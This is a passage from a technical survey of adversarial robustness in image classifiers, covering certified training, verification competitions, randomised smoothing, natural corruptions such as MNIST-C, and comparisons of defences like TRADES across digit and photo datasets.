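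A network's certified accuracy can be far below its accuracy under attack. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained an MNIST network on PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and it classified 93.8% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Its certified accuracy was about zero, but this does not suggest that the network was fragile, because the verifier could not finish the proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

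Even a successful proof guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same, which is wrong if the change to the image has turned one digit into another.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest conservative method. It replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer.

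Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂ from two pixels, and the input is (1, 0), a white pixel next to a black one. With ε = 0.3 and pixel values kept between 0 and 1, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1, and x₂ between 0 and 0.3. The output is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. If the classifier decides by the sign of this output, no permitted change can alter its decision. With ε = 0.5, both pixels can reach 0.5, so the lower bound falls to 0 and no longer certifies the decision.

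For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, it is convenient to describe the ranges by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. The new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU function then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. At the output, the image has a certificate if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

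The bounds are exact for a single unit, but they become too wide when a later layer combines units that share an input. A second unit might compute x₁ + x₂, which for ε = 0.3 lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Both units are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the next layer adds them, x₂ cancels and the true result is 2x₁, which lies between 1.4 and 2. IBP adds the two ranges instead and gets 1.1 to 2.3. To reach 1.1, x₂ would have to be 0.3 in the first unit and 0 in the second. If the classification is correct whenever the result is above 1.2, the classifier is robust here, but IBP can't prove it.

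Every further layer can add errors of this kind, and Mao and colleagues note that the total error grows exponentially with depth.

An exact verifier avoids the error by dividing the problem into cases. If the bounds on a ReLU unit's input include both negative and positive values, the verifier has to consider two cases. Twenty such units give up to about a million combinations, and a hundred give up to about 10³⁰. Good verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had yet shown that an exact method could handle networks with more than about 100,000 units. Even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

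### Wong and Kolter's outer polytope

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, found a compromise between intervals and exact search. They kept the equations that connect the layers, so the cancellation in the example above is not lost, and simplified only the ReLU units. If a unit's input a lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ below zero and u above it, the true output z is max(0, a). They allowed any z that satisfies

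z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

These three lines form a triangle around the bent ReLU curve. Replacing the curve with the triangle gives a set of outputs with flat sides and no dents, so finding its worst point is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The set contains every output the attacker can reach, so if its worst point still gives the right class, the image is robust.

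Solving a linear program for every image would take too long. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound on the solution, and they trained networks to make this bound as good as possible. On MNIST at a limit of 0.1, their network had a certified accuracy of 94.2% and an accuracy of 95.9% under PGD, so less than 2% of the images withstood PGD but could not be certified.

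Training the small MNIST network with this method still took five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Calculating the ranges ℓ and u requires a separate pass through the network for every input value (784 for an MNIST image, 150,528 for an ImageNet crop), and more passes for units whose sign is uncertain. Wong and Kolter considered the method completely infeasible for ImageNet without further shortcuts.

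### Networks that adapt to a crude bound

IBP needs only about two extra passes through the network, whatever the image size. Its bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, so researchers had expected to need something more precise. Gowal and colleagues put the IBP bounds into the training loss, computing half the loss from the unaltered image and half from the worst scores within the bounds. The network then learned weights that made the bounds tight. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.8% of the test images, and an exact verifier with ten minutes per image raised this only to 92.0%.

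They had to increase the limit gradually during training. Without the gradual increase, networks trained at a limit of 0.4 never exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so these networks were probably giving the same answer for every image, as some SVHN networks do in adversarial training.

An epoch on MNIST took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD training and two minutes for a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. The table gives both groups' results, converted from error rates.

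| Images | L∞ limit | Study | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Gowal and colleagues | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Gowal and colleagues | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 78.3% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 79.6% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
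| SVHN | 0.01 | Gowal and colleagues | 85.2% | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

(Wong and Kolter's text gives a certified accuracy of 57.9% on SVHN, slightly below the 59.3% in their table.)

The ImageNet network was the first with a useful L∞ certificate on that dataset. The certificate counts as useful because guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. But the network's clean accuracy was only 16%, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

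### The small limit on SVHN

The SVHN limit of 0.01 is thirty times smaller than the larger MNIST limit, yet certified accuracy on SVHN is still 30 points lower. SVHN was therefore much harder than the scores alone suggest. Even at 0.01, though, PGD cut an ordinary SVHN network's accuracy from 94.9% to 5.9%.

MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white, which probably explains much of this difference, as it does for adversarial training. A thresholding filter in the first layer removes the uncertainty about a black pixel, so later layers can't amplify it. No fixed cut-off does this for street photographs. Ding and colleagues also obtained much better certificates after rounding MNIST's pixel values, which fits this explanation.

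A small limit can also hide differences between methods. On SVHN at 0.01, IBP had a certified accuracy of 62.4% and the later version of Wong and Kolter's method had 62.0%, but on MNIST at 0.3 they had 92.0% and 73.1%. Gowal and colleagues found that Wong and Kolter's method was competitive at small limits but quickly got worse at larger ones.

SVHN looks easier to certify than CIFAR-10 in these results. With IBP training and the same choice of network designs, at least 62.4% of SVHN images have a certificate at 2/255 (about 0.008), compared with 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images. The SVHN figure is a minimum because it comes from proofs for a larger limit, which also cover every smaller limit.

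### Certified training under equal conditions

Newer methods train on a less pessimistic loss than IBP does. MTL-IBP, for example, takes a weighted average of the PGD loss, which usually underestimates the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, which overestimates it. Papers on such methods often quoted earlier results instead of rerunning the experiments, even when the verifier or its time limit had changed. Mao and colleagues therefore retrained eight methods with the same network design, tuned each one carefully and used the same verifier throughout.

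In published results on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3, the best certified accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.1% for interval bound propagation (IBP). Under equal conditions, the best method reached 93.95% and IBP 93.80%, a difference of 15 images out of 10,000. Much of the apparent progress on MNIST came from better tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer methods kept a clear lead, with 64.4% for MTL-IBP and 56.0% for IBP. At 8/255, the two were again almost equal.

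| Images and L∞ limit | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked | MTL-IBP, clean | MTL-IBP, attacked | MTL-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.7% | 35.9% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

Training for a certificate lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST but by 10 to 24 points on the photographs. This difference is a second reason, besides computing time, that proofs were most successful on digits.

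The comparison includes MNIST but not SVHN. Nearly all earlier papers on certified training report MNIST results, so Mao and colleagues could compare their results with published ones. But MNIST is of little use for ranking methods when they all score within a third of a point of each other.

### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared the programs that produce the proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen programs. A program earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with splitting the problem into cases, and it runs on graphics processors.

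Digits now have a small part in the competition. One set of tasks uses networks with seven layers of 250 units, trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10. Its designers set short time limits to encourage fast verification, which such small networks make possible. In another set, a generative network slants MNIST digits, and the verifier must prove that a classifier still recognises them. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters and works on ImageNet. Its tasks allow changes to as few as one pixel value or as many as all 150,528. These tasks test verifiers on selected images, so they don't give a certified accuracy for ImageNet.

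A new set of tasks shows that computing time still seriously limits robustness proofs. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the tasks, trained six networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. After 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 proofs were still unfinished, having used about 35 days of computing time in total.

Unfinished proofs can affect which network looks better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the proofs for another 6.6% of images were unfinished. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% unfinished. If all the unfinished images were robust, the wider network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. Nobody knows how many of those images are robust, so the certified accuracies do not settle which network is more robust.

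A certificate also depends on the program being correct. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once while solving 3,164 tasks, and an unfinished program by a single developer did so 955 times. Rounding is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers run networks with limited precision. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

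### Randomised smoothing and ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues reached full-size ImageNet by giving up on analysing the network. In randomised smoothing, an ordinary classifier f labels many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer. If f gives class A with probability p_A and no other class with probability above p_B, the smoothed answer can't change under any L2 change smaller than

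R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Suppose there are two classes and an attacker shifts the image by a vector δ. The noisy copies shift by the same amount, so their new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one. The worst possible f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the shift moves as many copies as possible across it. Even then, the probability of class A falls only from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

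The proof holds for any f, whatever its size or design. But nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from random copies, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.993. For σ = 0.5 and two classes, this gives an R of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, R could rise to about 1.9, but this takes a hundred times as much computation.

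On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 limit of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a limit of 3, they certified 12%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that adding adversarial training raised the share certified at 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Large images have one advantage, because they can tolerate more noise per pixel before the object becomes unrecognisable.

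Cohen and colleagues also tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where other certified defences worked too. On both, they showed that smoothing could outperform them, partly because it allows larger networks.

### Do certificates make datasets comparable?

A stronger attack within the same perturbation limit cannot lower a network's score below its certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has a true robust accuracy between 93.9% and 94.6% on MNIST, and the one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is between 35.4% and 36.0%. Because these ranges are narrow, they are much better than scores under attack alone for comparing two defences on the same images.

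Certified accuracy still can't be used to rank defences across datasets. Wong and Kolter used the same network design, training method, norm and perturbation limit on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and certified accuracy was 94.2% on MNIST and 65.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a gap of 29 points. Clothing is harder to classify even without an attacker, but with ordinary training the clean accuracies were 98.9% and 90.6%, a gap of only 8 points. The rest of the gap arises because clothing classifiers are harder to defend, or because their robustness is harder to prove.

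Different norms make the comparison even harder. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet crop, alters each value by about a third of 1/255. The smoothing certificate therefore guarantees robustness to L∞ changes only up to that size. The MNIST certificates cover L∞ changes of 0.3, which is more than 200 times as large. The pixel scale can also differ. Gowal and colleagues left one earlier method out of their main comparison because its designers had rescaled the images, which changed the meaning of ε.

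A proof at one limit also holds at smaller limits, so some certified results can be compared across datasets at an equal limit. The best network that Mao and colleagues trained for MNIST at 0.1 has a certified accuracy of 98.5%, so it has at least that at 8/255 (about 0.031). Their best CIFAR-10 network has 35.4% at 8/255. This is strong evidence that digits are easier to defend, but not that one training method is better than another. The SVHN certificates cannot be used for this comparison because a proof at 0.01 gives no guarantee at a limit about three times as large.

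## From digits to real-world images: blur, contrast and other natural changes

Attacks and certificates concern changes within a stated limit, but a camera or the weather can alter an image far more. For example, a long exposure may brighten every pixel by 0.5, and people can usually still read the digit. On MNIST, networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes performed worse than an ordinary network under many natural changes, probably because of the thresholds they had learned.

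### Fifteen ways to spoil a digit

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) altered the MNIST test images in 15 ways: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, four geometric changes (shear, scaling, rotation and translation), brightening, fog, splotches, a dotted line, a zigzag, a vertical stripe with inverted pixels, and a version that shows only the digit's edges. They chose these from 31 candidates and set the strength of each so that it lowered networks' accuracy but left the digit legible, judging legibility by eye.

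MNIST-C's altered images are made without an attacker, so they are the same for every model. Scores from different papers are therefore directly comparable, and a stronger attack can't lower them later.

Mu and Gilmer tested an ordinary convolutional network and three adversarially trained ones, one using Mądry and colleagues' method and two from Wang and Yu's work. They also tested ABS, which redraws each digit, and a capsule network, in which each group of units represents a part of the image and its position.

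| Test images | Ordinary network | Trained with Mądry and colleagues' method | Capsule network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 82.5% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 16.3% | 52.1% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
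| Translation | 56.3% | 53.8% | 63.7% | 50.2% |
| Edges only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 62.8% |
| Average of all 15 and the unmodified images | 91.2% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 82.5% |

Wang and Yu's two networks averaged 78.9% and 81.1%, so all three adversarially trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. The networks had different designs, which may explain part of the gap.

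Five changes (brightening, impulse noise, the stripe, fog and the zigzag) account for over nine tenths of the gap between the first two columns, while blur and shear contribute almost nothing. Mu and Gilmer also report a measure that, for each change, divides a network's loss of accuracy by the ordinary network's loss, then averages the ratios. On this measure the network in the second column does 4.5 times worse than the ordinary one. But brightening alone contributes about two fifths of that figure. Its ratio is 28, because the ordinary network lost only 1.9 points on brightened digits.

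### Why brightening can hide a digit from a robust network

Mu and Gilmer blame thresholding, and the pair of filters that undoes a change of 0.3 shows how this could happen:

ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)

On an ordinary digit, the filters output 0 for the black background and 0.4 for the white strokes. Brightening every pixel by 0.7, up to a maximum of 1, raises the background to 0.7 and leaves the strokes at 1. A person can still see the digit, but the filters output 0.4 for both strokes and background, so their output no longer shows it. A network without such filters still receives a difference of 0.3 between strokes and background.

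Impulse noise instead switches random pixels fully to black or white, which thresholds can't undo. ABS, which had withstood few-pixel attacks much better than Mądry and colleagues' network, also did best under impulse noise. The improvement on edge images is also consistent with this explanation, since those images are purely black and white.

Thresholding can't be the whole story, though. The capsule network did even worse on brightened digits, and it had no adversarial training.

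The type of adversarial training also affects accuracy. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports an average accuracy of 87.0% on the 15 altered versions for a network trained against L2 changes. Mu and Gilmer's L∞-trained network averages 78.8%. An L2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by a lot, so thresholds help the network less.

Networks trained for randomised smoothing show a similar weakness. In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), a network trained only with Gaussian noise classified 91.6% of the brightened digits correctly, but one that also had adversarial training classified 68.7% correctly. The paper's own method classified only 64.5% correctly despite having the largest certified distances on average over MNIST-C, so an average over many kinds of change can hide a failure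 on one of them.

### A result that held on digits and on ImageNet

In tests on MNIST, adversarial training made natural changes harder for models to handle. Mu and Gilmer note, however, that in earlier work it had dramatically improved accuracy on a similar collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

Training with random noise gave a more consistent result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise did significantly better than ordinary ones on both MNIST-C and its ImageNet counterpart, ImageNet-C. The best noise level was also about the same for both, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a quick experiment on digits would have pointed to the right setting for ImageNet, which takes far longer to train on.

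### Low-contrast and high-contrast house numbers

If you know which change to expect, you can train on it. When Mu and Gilmer retrained their ordinary network on one kind of altered digit and tested it on the same kind, accuracy averaged 99.2%. When they trained it on every kind except the one being tested, the average rose only from 91.2% to 92.6%. That gain came entirely from off-centre digits, without which the average would have fallen slightly.

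Often nobody has labelled examples of the expected change. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, therefore trains a second network to imitate the change. This network, G, takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, and returns the same scene under different conditions. Training then looks for parameters θ that work well under the worst conditions G can produce:

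min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

Here Δ is the set of permitted values of δ. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ limits the size of δ, this is ordinary adversarial training.

For the SVHN experiment, Robey trained classifiers on low-contrast house numbers and tested them on high-contrast ones. G learned from unlabelled images of both kinds, with no pairs showing the same house number at two contrasts. G splits an image into a content code and a style code, δ, then combines the content code with new values of δ.

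The thesis compares three ways of using G. Model-based robust training (MRT) tries several random values of δ and keeps the one with the highest loss. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) also draws random values but trains on all of them. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) uses gradients to search for the worst δ, as PGD does for pixels. The table gives accuracy on the test images when MRT tries ten random values, MAT takes ten gradient steps and MDA draws five random values.

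| Dataset and change from training to test | Ordinary training | PGD training | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 35.2% | 32.9% | 58.1% | 62.1% | 40.7% |
| SVHN, day to night | 33.3% | 30.6% | 66.5% | 63.2% | 19.3% |
| SVHN, colour to grey | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 51.8% |
| MNIST, grey to coloured background | 87.8% | 75.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% | not tested |

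On contrast, MDA did 27 points better than ordinary training, and PGD training did slightly worse. The MNIST result used a hand-coded rule for colouring the background instead of a learned G.

Random draws beat the gradient search, even though random noise is a poor attack on pixels. Robey attributes this to MAT searching only near its starting point, while random draws cover the whole range of conditions. The number of dimensions probably matters too. A style code has only a handful of numbers, compared with 3,072 pixel values, so a few random draws can come close to the worst case.

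The PGD figures should be read with caution because Robey used a limit of 0.3, which is normal for MNIST but almost ten times the usual SVHN limit. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, some SVHN networks stopped learning at a limit of 12/255. A network robust to changes of 0.3 should lose much of its clean accuracy, but Robey's matched the ordinary network on grey house numbers. Perhaps the pixel scale was different, or the training had little effect. Either way, the comparison doesn't show how a change in contrast affects a well-trained robust SVHN network.

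An earlier paper on the method, *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), reports higher accuracies for the same kind of contrast change: 55.9% for ordinary training, 57.9% for PGD training and 74.3% for MRT. A rival method that learns from the same unlabelled high-contrast images reaches only 54.6%, so access to those images doesn't explain MRT's gain by itself. The comparison doesn't include the simpler method of stretching every image to the full range from black to white before classifying it, which might remove much of the difference in contrast without a learned model.

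The approach also helped on ImageNet. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* reports training G on ten classes of photographs and using it to train classifiers for 50 other classes. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightened photographs, from 20.9% to 31.1% with snow, and from 8.7% to 24.6% with fog. The paper claims even larger gains over AugMix, but something must have gone wrong with that baseline, because its accuracy on three of the five changes was about 1% or less, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes.

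Robey gave the classifiers in the contrast experiment no labelled high-contrast images, whereas Ding and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 networks for each exposure. Robey's approach is closer to what happens when someone installs a new camera.

### Robustness carried from one set of digits to another

Digit datasets differ in many ways at once, including handwriting, typefaces, colours and backgrounds. *Robustified Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that robustness learned on one dataset may not carry over directly to another. *DART* (2024) reports results for networks trained on SVHN and tested on four other collections. These include SYN, which contains computer-generated digits, USPS, which contains handwritten digits from envelopes, and MNIST-M, which places MNIST's digits on patches of colour photographs.

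The table compares DANN with adversarial training on SVHN. DANN makes the network's features similar for the old and new images but includes no adversarial training.

| Test digits | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | DANN, clean | DANN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN | 94.8% | 90.4% | 93.8% | 79.2% |
| USPS | 90.2% | 81.4% | 88.0% | 67.4% |
| MNIST | 82.3% | 74.7% | 82.6% | 64.0% |
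| MNIST-M | 55.7% | 35.5% | 51.8% | 20.2% |

A good deal of the robustness carried over. On MNIST, the two networks were equally accurate without an attack, but the adversarially trained one was 11 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack. However, this test was much easier than the usual MNIST test. DANN, which had no defence, still got 64.0% accuracy, while the undefended network in Schott and colleagues' study fell to zero at a perturbation limit of 0.3.

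A more common way to reuse a network is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small number of labelled images from the new dataset. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, fine-tuned an SVHN network on 600 MNIST digits, with no adversarial training at either stage. Its accuracy under FGSM attack was 85.0%, compared with 50.9% for a network trained on the 600 digits alone. The attack was limited to changing each pixel by 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.06 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

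Another experiment in the same paper suggests that FGSM missed many adversarial examples. The group fine-tuned an MNIST network on 74 USPS digits, then attacked it with examples made on the original MNIST network. These examples reduced its accuracy to 17.5%, lower than under FGSM with full access to the fine-tuned network. A transferred attack doing more damage than one with full access is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Testing with PGD or AutoAttack would show how much of the 85.0% remains under a stronger attack.

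In the same experiment, a network trained independently on the USPS digits kept over 80% accuracy under the borrowed adversarial examples. Fine-tuning a publicly available network is riskier, because attackers can develop their attacks on the public version, which closely resembles the fine-tuned one.

### ImageNet networks retrained on digits

On MNIST, adversarial training teaches a network to round pixels, which is useless for photographs. Adversarial training on photographs seems to teach something more general. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) took ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training and retrained their last few layers on smaller datasets. The network that transferred best had been trained against L2 changes of up to 3, even though its clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 57.9%, compared with 76.1% for the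 ordinary network.

After retraining, the order was reversed. The table gives clean accuracy, with the number of labelled digits used for retraining.

| New dataset and labelled images | From an ordinary ImageNet network | From an adversarially trained one | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 68.7% | 83.8% | 12.8% |
| MNIST, 1,600 | 94.5% | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| SVHN, 1,600 | 62.1% | 77.8% | 19.6% |
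| SVHN, 25,600 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| SVHN, all 73,257 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |

When networks pretrained on ImageNet were then trained on 1,600 house-number images, adversarial pretraining gave almost 16 points higher accuracy than ordinary pretraining. The gain fell to less than one point with the full set of house numbers, where training from scratch did better than either. Utrera and colleagues think that the adversarially trained network relies more on shapes and less on textures, which would help with digits. As evidence, they tested both networks on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of other pictures, which keeps shapes but replaces textures. The adversarially trained network got 20.1% right and the ordinary one 11.4%.

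These results do not measure robustness. The retraining used unmodified images, and Utrera and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks lost more robustness as more of their layers were retrained.

### What small digit images leave out

Low resolution is the most obvious limitation of digit datasets, but it may not be the most serious. Shafahi and colleagues found that enlarging MNIST digits did not make them as hard to defend as CIFAR-10 photographs. Utrera and colleagues shrank photographs of 101 kinds of object to 32 × 32 pixels, and their retrained networks still recognised 79% to 84% of the photographs. Images that small can evidently contain enough detail to distinguish many kinds of object.

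The number of classes has a clearer effect. CIFAR-100 photographs are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes instead of 10. With 50,000 training images for each dataset, Utrera and colleagues' networks trained from scratch reached a clean accuracy of 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 79.4% on CIFAR-100. More classes also give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, though these figures don't measure how much that matters.

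In the *DART* results, backgrounds had a large effect on accuracy. MNIST and MNIST-M contain the same handwriting, but the adversarially trained SVHN network's clean accuracy was 27 points lower and its robust accuracy 39 points lower on MNIST-M, where photographs replace the black background. SVHN backgrounds are mostly walls and neighbouring digits, so even adversarial training on SVHN exposes a network to little clutter.

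MNIST has almost no variation in viewpoint. Its digits are centred, and moving them off-centre cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 56.3%. Training on shifted digits easily fixed this, raising accuracy to 99.1%. But photographs of a car from the front and the side show different parts of it, and rotating or shearing a flat digit can't imitate that.

Weather effects added to digit images also only roughly imitate real weather. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* includes tests on street-sign images with increasing amounts of haze, snow and rain, using models trained on clear and mildly affected images. PGD adversarial training raised accuracy from 47.5% to 53.4% in the heaviest haze but lowered it from 66.9% to 60.5% in the heaviest rain. Whether adversarial training helps on street signs therefore depends on the type of change, as it does on digits.

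## Comparing defences when the datasets, limits and training differ

A defence's robust accuracy depends partly on the images, the perturbation limit, the attack, the network and the training schedule, and two published scores usually differ in several of these. Changing the attack alone can reverse which of two datasets looks easier to defend. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. Under ten-step PGD, it scored higher on SVHN (58.3%) than on CIFAR-10 (54.1%), but under AutoAttack it scored lower on SVHN (44.0%) than on CIFAR-10 (49.0%).

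### The limits in use

The table lists the L∞ limits that researchers use most on each dataset, and others that appear in published tests.

| Dataset | Usual limit | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (76.5/255) | 0.1, 0.4 |
| SVHN | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.01, 4/255, 12/255, 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 2/255, 16/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 (0.031) | 1/255, 16/255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | 1/255, 8/255, 16/255 |

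The usual perturbation limit on MNIST is 19 times the one on ImageNet, and large enough to turn some digits into others. Researchers chose these limits partly by what networks could withstand, so easy datasets get a larger limit than hard ones. This makes the scores closer together than they would be at a single limit.

Scores on the same dataset are also hard to compare when the limits differ. A limit of 0.05 on SVHN is 12.75/255, almost 60% above the usual 8/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, ten-step PGD training on SVHN scored about 14 points lower at 12/255 than at 8/255. A defence tested at 0.05 can therefore score much lower than an equally good one tested at 8/255.

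### TRADES and its many scores

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label for an altered image. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits this into two demands. The network should label the clean image correctly, and its class probabilities should change as little as possible under attack. For one image, the loss is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

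Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. For lists p and q, it equals the sum of pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) over all classes k, and it is zero when the lists are the same.

Suppose there are two classes, and the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6. The first term of the loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is 0.23, and at the usual weight of 6 it adds 1.36. Nearly all the loss comes from the change in the probabilities, although the network still gives the right answer. Ordinary adversarial training would have a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51.

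Zhang and colleagues trained three convolutional networks with TRADES on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, always with λ = 6 and a limit of 8/255.

| Network | SVHN, ten-step PGD | SVHN, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 54.4% | 41.4% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 58.3% | 44.0% | 54.1% | 49.0% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 60.5% | 47.1% | 55.4% | 50.7% |

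Scores for the same method on SVHN at the same limit range from 41.4% to 60.5%. AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 13 to 14 points on SVHN but only by about 5 on CIFAR-10, so SVHN goes from the higher score to the lower for all three networks. A larger network doesn't always score higher. After TRADES training, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, pretrained on other images, scored 46.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which was lower than the ResNet-18 with fewer than 12 million parameters.

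Many papers report how far a new method outperforms TRADES, but the size of that lead depends on which version of TRADES they use. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), proposes smoothed adversarial versions of a family of loss functions that includes cross-entropy, and compares them with the version of TRADES that Gowal and colleagues developed in 2020. It gives separate scores for AutoAttack and a form of PGD, each as an average and standard deviation over three training runs, and reports higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting.

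Reporting results under both attacks and the variation between runs lets a reader judge whether a small lead is real. The comparison still covers only that version of TRADES. Subtracting the TRADES score in one paper from a new method's score in another would mix the effect of the method with that of the network. In the table above, the network alone changes the score by almost 6 points.

### How PRBench trains its networks

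A benchmark can remove many of these differences by training every method the same way. PRBench, which Zhang and colleagues built, contains 229 trained models, ten network designs and thirteen training methods. Its seven datasets are MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, 50 classes of ImageNet, and CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet photographs. Most networks trained for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 that fell tenfold after epoch 75 and again after epoch 90.

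Six of the methods are forms of adversarial training, all with ten attack steps.

| Method | Image that the network learns to label | Added penalty | Weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | altered | none | none |
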